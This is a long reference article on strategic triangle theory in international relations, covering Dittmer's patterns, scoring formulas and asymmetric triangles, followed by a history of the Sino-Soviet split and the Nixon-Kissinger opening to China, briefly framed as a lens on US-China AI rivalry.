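# The strategic triangle and triangular diplomacy as a model for a three-way AI rivalry

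## What makes three powers a strategic triangle

A strategic triangle is a set of three powers in which relations between any two depend on each one's relations with the third. In *The Strategic Triangle*, the American political scientist Lowell Dittmer (1981) gave the idea its usual form, a simple game whose three players are the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Triangular diplomacy is the related policy, in which a state uses its relations with each of two rivals to gain concessions from the other. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger practised it in the early 1970s, and much of what people believe about triangles comes from that one episode.

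A third power gives each of the first two a new way to hurt the other. When there are only two powers, A and B, each can reward or hurt the other directly. Once C arrives, A can also hurt B by being kind to C, without doing anything to B itself. B now has to examine every friendly gesture between A and C for how it might harm B. Brantly Womack, another American political scientist, compares the problem to gravity in his chapter *Multilateral Asymmetry* (2015). Physicists who know the momentum of two bodies, such as the earth and the sun, can predict their paths accurately, but the uncertainty changes fundamentally when more bodies interact at the same time. Two states can take turns responding to each other, while each of three has to deal with two others at once, and what one of them does may depend on the other.

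### Dittmer's conditions

In 1981 Dittmer named two preconditions. Each of the three players must recognise that all three matter strategically, and each player's relationship with the third must affect the relationship between any two. More than thirty years later Dittmer (2014), in *Japan, China and the American Pivot*, gave a fuller list:

- Each participant is sovereign and rational. Sovereign means free to decide its foreign policy by its own view of the national interest. Rational means able to manoeuvre when that is expedient, without too much hindrance from alliance commitments or ideological dogma.
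- Each bilateral relationship is contingent on the two participants' relations with the third.
- Each participant is essential, at least in the sense that its "defection" would critically shift the strategic balance.

Defense.info's *China’s Asia*, a review of Dittmer's book of that name, reports the same conditions, so he seems to have settled on them.

Under the earlier version, there is no triangle until all three governments see one. The later version defines a triangle by the powers' weight and freedom instead, so on a literal reading three powers could form one before their leaders noticed. This difference probably matters little in practice, since a state that could upset the balance by changing sides is hard to overlook for long.

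Dittmer counts only international payoffs. He explicitly leaves out factions, ministries and the psychology of leaders because he thinks a state's reasons for playing have no bearing on the logic of the game. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* (2017), however, describes half a century of failed predictions about Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and attributes much of the failure to analysts who reasoned from interests and neglected how the Russian and Chinese elites understood themselves.

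Dittmer classifies the tie between each pair of powers as either positive (friendly) or negative (hostile). He calls this a necessary simplification, one that security planners, banks and risk insurers make all the time. Three ties with two possible signs give eight combinations, or four patterns if one ignores which country is in which position: the ménage à trois, the romantic triangle, the stable marriage and the unit veto. Some ties are hard to classify. By 2004, for example, China had replaced the United States as Japan's leading trade partner, while political relations between the two countries were getting colder. Anyone applying the model to them has to decide whether trade or politics determines the sign.

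### Tripolarity, alliances and other threesomes

Tripolarity is a distribution of power among three great powers, whatever their alignments. It can exist without a strategic triangle. If a treaty or shared ideology tied two of them so closely that neither would consider leaving the other, the world would still be tripolar but would have only two sides.

A triangle can also exist among powers of unequal strength. China was the weakest of the three in the Cold War. In 2017, the Asan Forum warned against treating the same three powers as equals, because the United States was still dominant. According to its essay, many people had dropped the idea of a triangle after the Soviet collapse because Russia looked too weak or too dependent on the West, and China too integrated into the world economy. In Dittmer's terms, Russia seemed to have lost both its weight and its room to manoeuvre.

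An alliance is a formal tie, usually between two states, about the use of force against others. Dittmer treats it as something that can occur within a triangle, a "stable marriage" backed by a written agreement that the two states will honour to some degree, though realists would expect less compliance. Yet a tight enough alliance also removes the freedom that his definition requires, and he does not say how tight is too tight. He counts the United States, Japan and China as a triangle even though Japan has kept a security treaty with the United States since the early 1950s. His evidence is that whenever the United States and China drew closer, Japan hurried to improve its own relations with both, for fear of a deal that would exclude it. That does look like a contingent tie, but the case is borderline under his definition.

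Most groups of three states are far from being strategic triangles. Brazil, Norway and Japan have three sets of bilateral relations, but a quarrel between Norway and Japan would change little for Brazil. A given group of three can also move in and out of triangular relations over time. In *Strategic Triangles Reshaping International Relations in East Asia*, Rozman examines the region's important groups of three one by one and concludes that triangularity declined in the 2020s as the division into two camps hardened.

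### The rejoicing third

The reasoning predates the Cold War and began with people rather than states. In his 1902 essay *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, Georg Simmel argued that going from two members to three changes a group more than any later addition. In one of his examples, a single servant tends to identify with the employer. Two servants can unite against him, but he can also use their jealousy of each other to keep both obedient. A group of three can also have a majority, which is impossible with two.

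Simmel thought a third party could mediate between the other two, profit from their quarrel, or start a quarrel in order to rule them. He called the one who profits the *tertius gaudens*, the rejoicing third, and Dittmer uses the same term for the United States between China and Japan. Simmel distinguished two versions of this case. In one, the two parties are already enemies and therefore court the third, and the real fight begins when the third chooses. In the other, they are enemies only because both are courting the third, so the choice ends the fight by leaving them nothing to compete for. In both, the third does best before choosing, while it can still set conditions.

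According to Simmel, how strong the third power must be depends on the other two. If they are evenly matched, a very small addition of strength decides the outcome, which is why tiny parties in a divided parliament can demand so much for their support. But in the sixteenth century, when people called France and Spain the scales of the European balance and England its tongue, Simmel thought England could play that role only because its potential strength was considerable. Power held in reserve at a distance loses much of its effect, so a weak state standing aside would not have commanded much respect.

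The advantage disappears when the other two unite. Simmel illustrates this with the English monarchy after 1066. William the Conqueror ruled Normans and Anglo-Saxons who lived under different laws, and the crown could stand between the two peoples and override much of both sets of laws. As the peoples merged, royal power declined.

The sociologist Theodore Caplow made the question of strength more exact in 1956. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978), which later put his theory in mathematical form, lists the theory's assumptions. A stronger member of a threesome can control a weaker one and will try to. Controlling two others is better than controlling one, which is better than controlling none. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. The theory also assumes that if a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a coalition that doesn't benefit the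 weaker member, the weaker member will find a better coalition to resist with.

Caplow's theory predicts coalitions from the members' starting strengths alone. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker members combine, because together they outweigh the strongest and neither has to obey the other. If they are 4, 2 and 1, Caplow expects no coalition, because the two weaker members cannot match the strongest even together, and the strongest needs no partner. If they are 4, 3 and 2, the middle member gains nothing by becoming the strongest's junior partner, so it seeks a coalition with the weakest, while the strongest would accept either partner. The theory does not predict which of the two the weakest will join, but the weakest is in the winning coalition either way.

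Caplow's assumption that strengths add makes it possible to state precisely Dittmer's requirement that each player be essential. Let the two rivals have strengths *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, and let the third power have strength *c*. The third power's choice decides who comes out ahead only if *b* + *c* > *a*, or equivalently if *c* is larger than the gap *a* − *b*. A third power of strength 3 can decide between rivals of 100 and 98, but not between rivals of 100 and 90. A country can therefore become essential, or stop being so, while its own strength stays the same, because the gap between the other two has narrowed or widened. National strength does not add up this neatly, and Dittmer's phrase about critically shifting the balance leaves more to judgement.

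Caplow asked who would combine against whom. Dittmer's scheme also includes a power on good terms with two others that are enemies of each other, the position that made the American opening to China famous.

### Hard and soft triangles

Womack distinguishes soft from hard triangles by how strongly the third party affects the other two states' relationship. As Yagodka and Wang summarise the distinction in *Interactive model of the China-US-Russia triangle relationship* (2024), the third party in a soft triangle influences that relationship without determining it, and a state that dislikes its position can turn to partners elsewhere. In a hard triangle, the third party affects all the bilateral relationships at once, and the structure limits each state's choices. Yagodka and Wang consider the hard triangle a better description of a strategic triangle.

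Womack thinks that soft influence is normal in international relations, where third parties influence most bilateral relationships but determine few of them. His example of an essentially multilateral situation is the United States, Taiwan and the People's Republic of China from 1950 to 2008. This example fits Dittmer's definition slightly awkwardly, since Taiwan is so much smaller than the other two. Each of the three relationships clearly affected the others, but it is debatable how much the overall balance depended on Taiwan's choices. A triangle can apparently be hard without all three members having great weight.

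A country can also reduce a triangle's hardness, or "soften" it, by building ties outside it, as Long (2018) describes in *The US, Brazil and Latin America*. China was the obvious outside partner for South American governments between Washington and Brasília. Long judged that China's presence was still too narrow to serve as a general alternative, because it consisted mostly of trade and investment, and 95 per cent of the money from its development and export banks had gone to Brazil, Ecuador and Venezuela.

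### A triangle and a near miss

The United States, the Soviet Union and China met every condition in 1972. China was free to manoeuvre. Its treaty of alliance with Moscow still had eight years to run, but the two had fought on their border in 1969 and the treaty no longer restrained either of them, which suggests that a power's freedom should be judged by its conduct rather than the treaties it has signed. The ties were contingent. Dittmer attributes Washington's bargaining power to each communist power's "jealousy" that the other might get a better deal from the Americans. All three powers were also essential. China was much weaker than the Soviet Union, but the strategic balance depended heavily on whether China was Moscow's enemy or its ally, and all three governments acted as if they knew this.

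A small client can cause trouble between two great powers without holding the balance between them. North Korea, as Dittmer described it in 2014, was in this position between the United States and China. China was its formal ally, its largest trade partner and investor, and its main supplier of food and energy aid. North Korea could still cause trouble: in 2003 China convened the six-party talks because it feared that the United States would use force against the North as it had in Iraq. But a government that depends on one patron for food and fuel has little freedom to offer itself to the other side. If North Korea did defect, China would lose a buffer on its border, but the two great powers would stay roughly where they were. Simmel had covered this case in an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, where he argued that a subordinate who depends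 entirely on two quarrelling superiors will often be crushed between them, while one with any power of its own, and some freedom to use it, becomes the rejoicing third.

Small size alone does not determine whether a state can be part of a strategic triangle. Vietnam is also a small neighbour of China, and Womack (2016), in *Managing the Vietnam-China-United States Triangle*, credits it with handling both China and the United States well since 2001. In his account, Vietnam has had real openings for leverage but has constantly risked alienating one of the two. He also notes that any state's dealings with China and the United States look triangular because the two are each other's principal concern.

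The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence and watch each other closely, while other states and coalitions control things that both want, so people now ask whether the AI rivalry is a strategic triangle. The theory may help predict what all three powers will do if one of these outsiders has enough independence and influence to count as the third. Otherwise, the contest is between the United States and China alone.

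## The four patterns and the roles within them

The eight possible combinations of signs form four patterns: three pluses, three minuses, a single minus, and a single plus. The single-minus pattern covers three combinations, depending on which two powers have fallen out, and the single-plus pattern covers another three, depending on which two are friends. Dittmer named three of the patterns in 1981 and, according to Yagodka and Wang, added the fourth, the unit veto, later. *Taiwan's Alternative Counterplots For Present Taiwan-U.S.-China Triangle Relations* (Ho and Liu, 2007) cites a later Dittmer essay, *The Strategic Triangle: A Critical Review*, for all four.

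Dittmer gives all the players one rule, which is to have as many positive ties and as few negative ones as possible. Good relations with both of the others are best, good relations with one come next, and a power should avoid bad relations with both if it can. How a power applies the rule depends on the pattern.

In a ménage à trois, all three ties are positive. The United States, Japan and China came close to this in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan had a security treaty with the United States, the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union, and Dittmer calls these decades the heyday of Sino-Japanese relations. Each member has to maintain two friendships and has some reason to worry about how close the other two are.

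In a romantic triangle, the pivot is on good terms with two wings that are hostile to each other. The United States was the pivot in 1972, when Nixon visited Beijing and signed arms agreements with Moscow, three years after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border. The pivot wants to stay friends with both wings and keep them from reconciling. Presumably it also wants to prevent a war between them, which would force it to choose a side. A wing can try to reconcile with the other wing or persuade the pivot to abandon the other wing.

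A stable marriage has two friendly spouses and an outcast. In 1950 China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year alliance, and Moscow then provided a loan and nearly 10,000 technical experts. The United States was the outcast. An outcast should try to win over one of the spouses, and each spouse should try to stop the other from befriending the outcast, because a spouse that does so becomes the pivot and its old partner becomes a wing. Mao's anger when Khrushchev made peace with the Americans at Camp David fits this pattern, though ideology also had a lot to do with it.

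The late 1960s loosely fit the unit veto, the pattern in which all three ties are negative. The United States was fighting a war in Vietnam against a government that both communist powers supported, and those two were close to war with each other. But Washington and Moscow were already discussing arms control, so their tie was not entirely negative. Any member of a unit veto gains by making peace with either of the others, and risks the other two making peace first.

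### Two rankings and a formula

For the group as a whole, Dittmer ranks the ménage first, then the romantic triangle, the marriage and the unit veto. This order follows the number of positive ties in each pattern, from most to fewest. For a single player, he ranks the pivot first, then the spouse, the ménage member and the outcast, leaving out the wing and the unit-veto member. A power would therefore rather have one friend and one enemy, as a spouse does, than two friends in a ménage. Dittmer explains that a player's satisfaction depends partly on how dissatisfied the others are, and in a ménage the others have two friends each as well.

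A small formula makes it possible to check whether the two rankings fit together. The example is this reference's own illustration, although it only adds a weight to a formula that the Taiwanese political scientist Bau Tzong-ho published in 1999. Each tie counts as +1 or −1, and the score of a power A facing B and C is:

score of A = (tie with B) + (tie with C) − *w* × (tie between B and C)

The weight *w* is how much a power gains from hostility between the other two, compared with how much it gains from a good tie with one of them.

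| Role | Own two ties | Tie between the other two | Score | Score at *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | +1, +1 | −1 | 2 + *w* | 3.5 |
| Spouse | +1, −1 | −1 | *w* | 1.5 |
| Ménage member | +1, +1 | +1 | 2 − *w* | 0.5 |
| Unit-veto member | −1, −1 | −1 | *w* − 2 | −0.5 |
| Wing | +1, −1 | +1 | −*w* | −1.5 |
| Outcast | −1, −1 | +1 | −2 − *w* | −3.5 |

At *w* = 1.5, the four roles that Dittmer ranks are in the order he gives. The spouse ranks above the ménage member only if *w* is greater than 2 − *w*, which means *w* must be above 1.

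The group ranking sets the upper limit on *w*. Each tie adds its value to the scores of the two powers that share it and subtracts *w* times its value from the third power's score, so the three scores add up to (2 − *w*) times the sum of the ties. At *w* = 1.5, the totals are 1.5 for the ménage, 0.5 for the romantic triangle, −0.5 for the marriage and −1.5 for the unit veto, which matches Dittmer's order. At *w* = 2 all four totals are zero, and above 2 the order reverses, so the group does best when all three powers are hostile to one another. Both rankings hold only when *w* is between 1 and 2.

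That range is narrow, and its lower limit is quite hard to meet. A state with *w* above 1 would give up one of its own friendships to set the other two against each other. This is believable for a government that fears the other two will combine against it, but less so for one that mostly wants to trade with both.

Other scholars have chosen different values. Narii (2017), in *The Impact of Trump Politics on US-China-Taiwan Relations*, reports Bau's scores, which match the table's when *w* is fixed at 1: 3 for the pivot, 1 for the spouse and the ménage member, −1 for the wing and the unit-veto member, and −3 for the outcast. Bau thus gives equal scores to roles between which Dittmer has a preference. In 1997 another Taiwanese political scientist, Yu-Shan Wu, had ranked the roles first by their number of friendly ties and then by whether the other two players get on. His order is pivot, ménage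 member, spouse, wing, unit-veto member, outcast, and the formula reproduces it when *w* is between 0 and 1. Dittmer, Bau and Wu in effect disagree about how much a player benefits from a quarrel between the other two.

### Why would anyone accept being a wing?

Dittmer thinks both wings willingly maintain a romantic triangle because they prefer it to their previous situation, which in his main case was roughly a unit veto. But at *w* = 1.5, a wing scores −1.5, which is lower than a unit-veto member's −0.5. When the pivot befriends both wings, each gains 2 points from its own friendship with the pivot and loses 3 from its rival's.

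No other value of *w* solves the problem. Reversing every sign in a triangle turns a ménage into a unit veto and a spouse into a wing, and it reverses the sign of every score. So whenever a spouse does better than a ménage member, a wing must do worse than a unit-veto member. Under this formula, Dittmer's ranking of the roles and his remark about wings cannot both be right. Wu's ordering puts the wing above the unit-veto member, but it also puts the ménage member above the spouse.

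If Dittmer is right about the wings, they must be getting something that the formula omits, and the obvious candidate is protection from attack. Moscow seriously considered a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear facilities and asked the Americans for their active or passive cooperation. An American government on good terms with both sides made such a strike less likely. The formula gives China one point for its American friend whether or not China faces an attack. For a wing to come out ahead of a unit-veto member, protection has to be worth more than 2*w* − 2 points. At *w* = 1.5 that is 1 point, the value of a single good tie, and protection from a nuclear attack seems worth more than that.

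The Soviet Union was in less danger, so protection does not explain its attitude very well. Unequal power may do better. Dittmer himself says that a good relationship with a strong nation is worth more than one with a weak nation, and Narii sets out a formula, which he credits to Ji Kailu and Brantly Womack, that takes this into account. If the three powers have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, then:

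score of A = *b* × (tie with B) + *c* × (tie with C) − ½(*b* + *c*) × (tie between B and C)

Under this version, a power does better as a wing than in a unit veto whenever the pivot is stronger than the other wing. If we multiply the last term by *w* (again this reference's own addition), the pivot must be more than *w*/(2 − *w*) times as strong as the other wing, or more than three times as strong at *w* = 1.5. In 1972 the United States was well over three times as strong as China on most measures, so Moscow gained more from its good tie with Washington than it lost from China's. The United States was not three times as strong as the Soviet Union, so China's willingness to be a wing still depends on protection or a lower *w*.

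A pivot that is weaker than both its wings fails this test with each of them, even at *w* = 1. If the wings still tolerate the pivot, they must be getting something else from it.

### Asymmetric triangles

The powers' strengths also affect their scores in each role. For three powers of strength 4, 2 and 1, the formula that Narii reports gives the strongest −4.5 as an outcast, the middle one −7.5 and the weakest −9. The choice of spouse also matters most to the weakest, which scores 5 with the strongest and only 1 with the middle power. Bau's original formula gives each power −3 as an outcast and 1 as a spouse.

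Dittmer (2014), in *Taiwan, China, and the US Pivot*, makes the same point without the arithmetic. He calls the disadvantages of being the outcast "prohibitive" for the weakest player and applies this to Taiwan under Chen Shui-bian, its president from 2000 to 2008. Mainland China's national capabilities grew from 1.91 times Taiwan's at the beginning of the 1990s to 8.96 times by 2008. This made bad relations with Beijing far more dangerous, and Chen's talk of independence had also strained relations with Washington. The United States, by contrast, was strong enough to withstand being an outcast in the 1950s.

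Womack has done the most to build inequality into the theory, partly with Wu in *Asymmetric Triangles and the Washington-Beijing-Taipei Relationship* (Womack and Wu, 2010). Inequality adds many cases, because three powers can all be equal, one can be stronger than two equals, two equals can be stronger than the third, or all three can differ. Yagodka and Wang describe how Wu Benli combined these four distributions with the eight combinations of signs to get 32 types, of which only eight are symmetrical. A list that long is hard to use, and most of the value of Womack's idea seems to lie in what he says about how powers of different sizes behave.

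Hao (2013), in *Rethinking the Triangle*, summarises Womack's account of Washington, Beijing and Taipei in the 1980s. The United States, the largest power, was the pivot because it could decide the outcome by siding with either of the others. It wanted to avoid crises and keep its position, which was easy as long as nothing changed. China, the middle power, was frustrated because it could imagine settling matters with Taiwan if the Americans stayed out. Taiwan was anxious because its fate depended on the United States. One would therefore expect the smallest power to try to keep the largest involved, and the middle power to try to get it out. Dittmer's signs alone would not predict this difference, because he would call both China and Taiwan wings, and two wings have the same ties and the same score.

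Womack also questions whether a quarrel between two powers benefits the third. He proposes an "inclusive" triangle, in which better relations between any two powers benefit the third. In the scoring formula, this makes *w* negative. A ménage member then scores higher than a pivot, and no power has a reason to keep the other two apart. Taiwan, for example, might find good relations between Washington and Beijing reassuring.

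Hao likes the idea but doubts that trade alone can bring it about. Trade between Japan and China grew sixfold from 1991 to 2011, yet China's image in Japan got worse, and good economic relations did little to contain the dispute over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) islands in 2012. He also finds that economic integration across the Taiwan Strait has not produced political or military trust. On this evidence, governments can grow much richer by trading with each other and still believe that a rival's friendships are dangerous.

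### Climbing to a better role

Wu named the six roles in the table, although he calls the ménage member a "friend", the spouse a "partner" and the unit-veto member a "foe". He also added to the theory the idea that a power in a poor role wants a better one. As Ho and Liu explain his argument, it can do this by making more friends or by increasing the discord between the other two. Dittmer credits Wu with this insight and builds on it, arguing that any nation in a triangle will try to improve its position because payoffs depend on position.

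An outcast can improve its position in four ways. At *w* = 1.5, it starts at −3.5 points. It gains 2 points by befriending one of the spouses, which makes it a wing, and 3 by splitting the spouses, which produces a unit veto. It gains 4 by befriending both, which creates a ménage, and 5 by splitting them and marrying one. Ho and Liu ranked the same four options for Taiwan, which they considered the outcast in 2005, in nearly the opposite order. They thought that a small state would find it very hard to split two large ones and would face their combined anger if the two found out. Marrying one against the other seemed harder still. They recommended improving relations with either Washington or Beijing in the short run and with both in the long run.

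In 1999 Taiwan tried to widen a split between the great powers and gave them something to agree on. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, during the Kosovo war, and relations between Washington and Beijing fell to a low point. This was a good moment for Taiwan to move closer to the Americans, but in July President Lee Teng-hui described Taiwan and the mainland as two states. Beijing suspected that Washington had approved the statement, and the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin then got President Clinton to reaffirm the one-China policy. The scoring formula includes the reward for each move but leaves out its difficulty and risk, which can matter more for a small state.

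According to Narii, Wu thinks that the tie between two states depends both on their own dealings over security, trade and ideology and on their relations with the third. An enemy's enemy is a friend, and a friend's enemy is an enemy. An enemy's friend is usually an enemy too, but if that friend is powerful, or the enemy is flexible, Wu thinks it may be better to court them to try to break up their alliance.

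Wu also noticed that one triangle can sit inside another. The United States and China belonged both to the large triangle with the Soviet Union and to a small one with Taiwan. Dittmer writes that Beijing would cooperate in the large triangle only if Washington abandoned Taiwan. Taiwan lost its position in the small triangle mainly because of events in the large one, so even skillful efforts to climb to a better role would have done little to prevent the loss.

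Wu later narrowed the choices for small states, arguing in *Pivot, Hedger, or Partner* (2017) that a lesser power caught between two competing great powers can play only one of the three roles in the title. He compares Taiwan with Ukraine. A pivot in this sense keeps about the same distance from both powers. A hedger leans towards one but maintains its relationship with the other and avoids committing to either. A partner sides with one of them. Dittmer's roles don't include the hedger, because a positive tie counts as +1 even if it is weaker than another.

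Shao (2016), in *A Trial Study of Simulation Politics*, used a role-playing game to examine whether a better role helps a player. Seven groups acted as European powers and negotiated over territory, which they could gain only at one another's expense. Shao recorded the pattern in nine of the triangles over nine rounds. The Russian group won. It had been the outcast in only 6 per cent of its observations, the lowest share of any group, and the pivot in 11 per cent, the highest. The French group was the outcast in 39 per cent and lost everything.

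These results are consistent with the ranking, although the cause may run the other way, since others want a strong player as a friend. The British group is an exception. It was the outcast more often than the Italians or the Austrians (33 per cent, against 22 and 20) but still finished second. Shao attributes this largely to its long alliance with Russia, by then much the strongest power, which supports the view that a player's choice of friends matters as well as the number of them.

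Pivots were rare. By a count of Shao's records, 57 of the 81 observations were stable marriages, 14 were unit vetoes, nine were romantic triangles (the pattern with a pivot) and one was a ménage. Shao's explanation is that a pivot gained little directly, because it could not attack either wing, and that each wing kept demanding its help against the other until the pivot had to choose. Land was the only prize in the game, which put pivots at a disadvantage. Still, players gained less from being the pivot, the role with the highest theoretical score, than the theory predicts.

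### Can two signs describe a relationship?

Ho and Liu object that the United States, as pivot, might be much friendlier with one wing than with the other, yet the formula scores both ties as +1. They therefore dropped the numbers and judged each period by its main events. Narii adds that neither Dittmer nor his successors say how to tell whether a tie is friendly or hostile. In practice, these scholars look at changes of leader, important agreements, new policies and whether exchanges are growing or shrinking.

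Without a test, competent people classify the same triangle differently. Wu (2005), in *From Romantic Triangle to Marriage?*, saw the United States as an "unwilling pivot" between Beijing and Taipei and thought the triangle was gradually becoming a marriage between Washington and Taipei, though he wasn't sure it would last. Ho and Liu, looking at 2004 and 2005, found a marriage between Washington and Beijing with Taiwan as the outcast. Classifications of the later Obama years also differ. Narii coded relations between the United States and China as hostile and both of Taiwan's ties as friendly, which makes Taiwan the pivot. Dittmer, writing in 2014, still saw the United States as the pivot.

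Such a disagreement over a single tie can move a country from the best role to the third best. At *w* = 1.5, changing the sign of the tie between the other two countries turns a pivot with 3.5 points into a ménage member with 0.5.

Dittmer's defence of the two signs as a necessary simplification is reasonable for clear cases, such as the tie between Moscow and Beijing in 1969. It is less convincing for two countries that are large trading partners and also prepare for war with each other. Dittmer's own descriptions suggest that he sees this difficulty. In his account of how Beijing has seen its triangle with Washington and Taipei, he writes of a "quasi-alliance", "quasi-ostracism" and a "quasi-marriage".

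In one passage, Dittmer uses a looser definition of the romantic triangle that requires only that the wings have better relations with the pivot than with each other. This is easier to apply because one can compare the three relationships without deciding whether any of them is hostile. But two wings on tolerable terms could then still be part of a romantic triangle, making that pattern hard to distinguish from a ménage. One could instead score ties on a scale, with +0.2 for a cool friendship and −0.7 for a serious rivalry. The formula would work just as well, but analysts who can't agree on whether a tie is positive or negative are unlikely to agree on a more precise score.

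### Can a state be treated as one player?

A government may damage its position abroad to strengthen its position at home. According to Dittmer, Chen Shui-bian took a radical line towards the mainland to mobilise his supporters, and Taiwan's role in the triangle deteriorated as a result. In December 2003 President Bush criticised him in front of the visiting Chinese premier. Chen's successor, Ma Ying-jeou, repaired relations with Beijing but, also with voters in mind, kept silent about where they were ultimately heading. A model that treats Taiwan as a single player trying to improve its role in the triangle would have predicted Ma's policy reasonably well and Chen's badly.

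Dittmer answered in 1981 that a state's reasons for playing have no bearing on the logic of the game. That seems right, since an outcast is badly placed whether its leaders got it there through miscalculation, ideology or an election campaign. But it is a poor defence of the theory as a means of prediction, because predicting what a state will do requires knowing whether it will follow the logic.

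Lin Jiwen's two-level model, which Yagodka and Wang describe, adds domestic politics to the triangle to fill the gap. Changes of leader, the political system and each player's ability to alter the status quo all help determine which ties are friendly. But the model needs much more information about each country, and domestic politics may be only part of the problem. Shao's players had no voters or ministries to satisfy, yet they still began to think like nationalists, taking revenge and keeping promises against their own interests.

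## The opening to China and what it achieved

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger could befriend both China and the Soviet Union only because the alliance between the two had collapsed into hostility. The treaty they signed in February 1950 obliged each to help the other if it was attacked by Japan or a state allied with Japan, which in practice meant the United States. Moscow was generous at first. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how the Soviets lent China money, sent technical experts, supplied missiles and modern aircraft, and in October 1957 promised a prototype atomic bomb.

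The friendship lasted about a decade. In 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes, which Mao saw as a threat to his authority. When China asked for help building submarines in 1958, Moscow instead proposed a jointly owned fleet, which Mao took as an attempt to control China militarily. In June 1959 the Soviet government went back on its promise of a bomb, saying that further help would endanger its talks with the Americans on a nuclear test ban. A year later it recalled all its experts. Moscow's dealings with Washington thus helped ruin its alliance with Beijing ten years before Kissinger tried to exploit the same sensitivity to such dealings.

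Chinese and Soviet negotiators almost settled their border in 1964. The Soviet side accepted that the boundary followed the main channel of the Amur and Ussuri rivers, which would have given China about 400 islands. Then Mao told Japanese visitors that Russia had acquired Vladivostok and much else about a century earlier, and that China had not yet presented its account. The Soviet delegation went home. Moscow began to build up its forces the next year. It had 14 divisions along the border in 1965, only two ready for combat, and between 27 and 34 in 1969. From 1967 it also stationed nuclear missiles there.

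On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet government counted 31 dead, while *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, gives about 50. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter a Soviet attack. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and Mao feared that China might be next. The Soviet leaders saw only Chinese aggression and apparently ordered the second, much larger battle on the island on 15 March. Fighting continued elsewhere on the border into the summer.

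### Soviet threats and an American leak

On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he couldn't predict the exact response, but that his government would be considerably concerned and would want to keep out of the conflict. Soviet officials also sounded out the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy that summer.

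Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the question was probably mere curiosity and that the chance of an attack was well below 50 percent. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed. He wrote on a staff paper that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

It is still unclear how serious the Soviet threats to strike China were. Dittmer believes that Moscow seriously considered a strike. Gerson finds no evidence that it seriously considered a nuclear strike, though it may have given more thought to conventional bombing. He argues that the threats were meant to force China into border talks. Coral Bell, an Australian scholar whom Dittmer quoted in 1981, thought the hints were so clumsy that the Soviets must have wanted the Chinese to hear them.

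On 27 August 1969 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. China's leaders had dismissed Soviet nuclear hints in March, but after Helms's remarks they immediately began to prepare for evacuations and told people in the cities to dig air-raid shelters. On 11 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and border talks followed in October. Mao still feared that the Soviets would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. That month he and the other central leaders left Beijing, and China put its small nuclear force on full alert.

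Dittmer's 2014 paper dates the airport meeting to 17 November 1970, more than a year too late. The mistake matters because Dittmer credits the United States, as pivot, with preventing further escalation, but China and the Soviet Union had stopped the border fighting and begun to negotiate almost two years before Kissinger reached Beijing. The Americans did influence the 1969 crisis, but partly by making the Soviet threat more believable to the Chinese.

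Washington was officially neutral between China and the Soviet Union. An interagency study argued that openly supporting either side would prevent the United States from gaining anything in its relations with the other. Kissinger thought that full support for China would practically be a declaration of war on the Soviet Union, but he wondered whether a neutral America could still lean slightly towards China, for example by promoting trade. Allen Whiting, a China specialist who briefed him that August, argued that Beijing now needed Washington as a counterweight. Others were less worried about China. William Hyland, a Soviet analyst on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States.

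### Messages through Warsaw and Pakistan

Nixon's interest in China preceded the border war. He ordered a review of China policy on 5 February 1969, almost a month before the ambush on Zhenbao. The State Department historians' guide to the documents of 1969 to 1972 describes the gestures that followed. The administration relaxed restrictions on trade and travel and reduced its reconnaissance flights over China. In September 1969 Nixon ended the navy's patrol of the Taiwan Strait, despite vigorous protests from Taipei. According to Burr, Kissinger told Beijing about the patrol through Pakistan. In December he learned that China had responded directly by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters.

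American and Chinese ambassadors also met in Warsaw. On 20 February 1970 the Chinese side invited the United States to send an envoy to Beijing. The State Department wanted to move slowly, but Nixon wanted high-level talks without preconditions and overruled the department. That spring American troops invaded Cambodia, and China cancelled the next meeting.

Nixon and Kissinger then relied on Pakistan, whose president, Yahya Khan, was on good terms with China and could carry messages without the State Department's knowledge. In October 1970 Nixon offered to send a secret envoy, and Zhou replied in December that one would be most welcome. In April 1971 China invited an American table-tennis team, and Zhou proposed a visit by Kissinger, Rogers or the president. On 10 May Nixon agreed to visit and suggested that Kissinger first meet Zhou in secret (*Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai*).

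### Kissinger in Beijing

Kissinger flew from Pakistan to Beijing on 9 July and spent seventeen hours with Zhou over two days. Kissinger (1971), in *My Talks with Chou En-lai*, his report to Nixon, wrote that Zhou went straight to Taiwan, his "fundamental concern". Before China would establish diplomatic relations, Zhou said, the United States had to:

- recognise Taiwan as a province and inalienable part of China;
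- recognise the People's Republic as China's only legitimate government;
- withdraw all its forces from Taiwan and the Taiwan Strait within a limited period;
- regard its defence treaty with Taipei as invalid.

Kissinger accepted none of this outright. He said that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of the Vietnam War and could leave when it ended, and that withdrawing the rest would depend on relations with Beijing. Zhou agreed to wait for recognition, well into a second Nixon term if necessary, in return for three assurances. The United States would not support "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", would not support Taiwan's independence movement, and would not let Japanese troops move into Taiwan. Kissinger told him this would be American policy.

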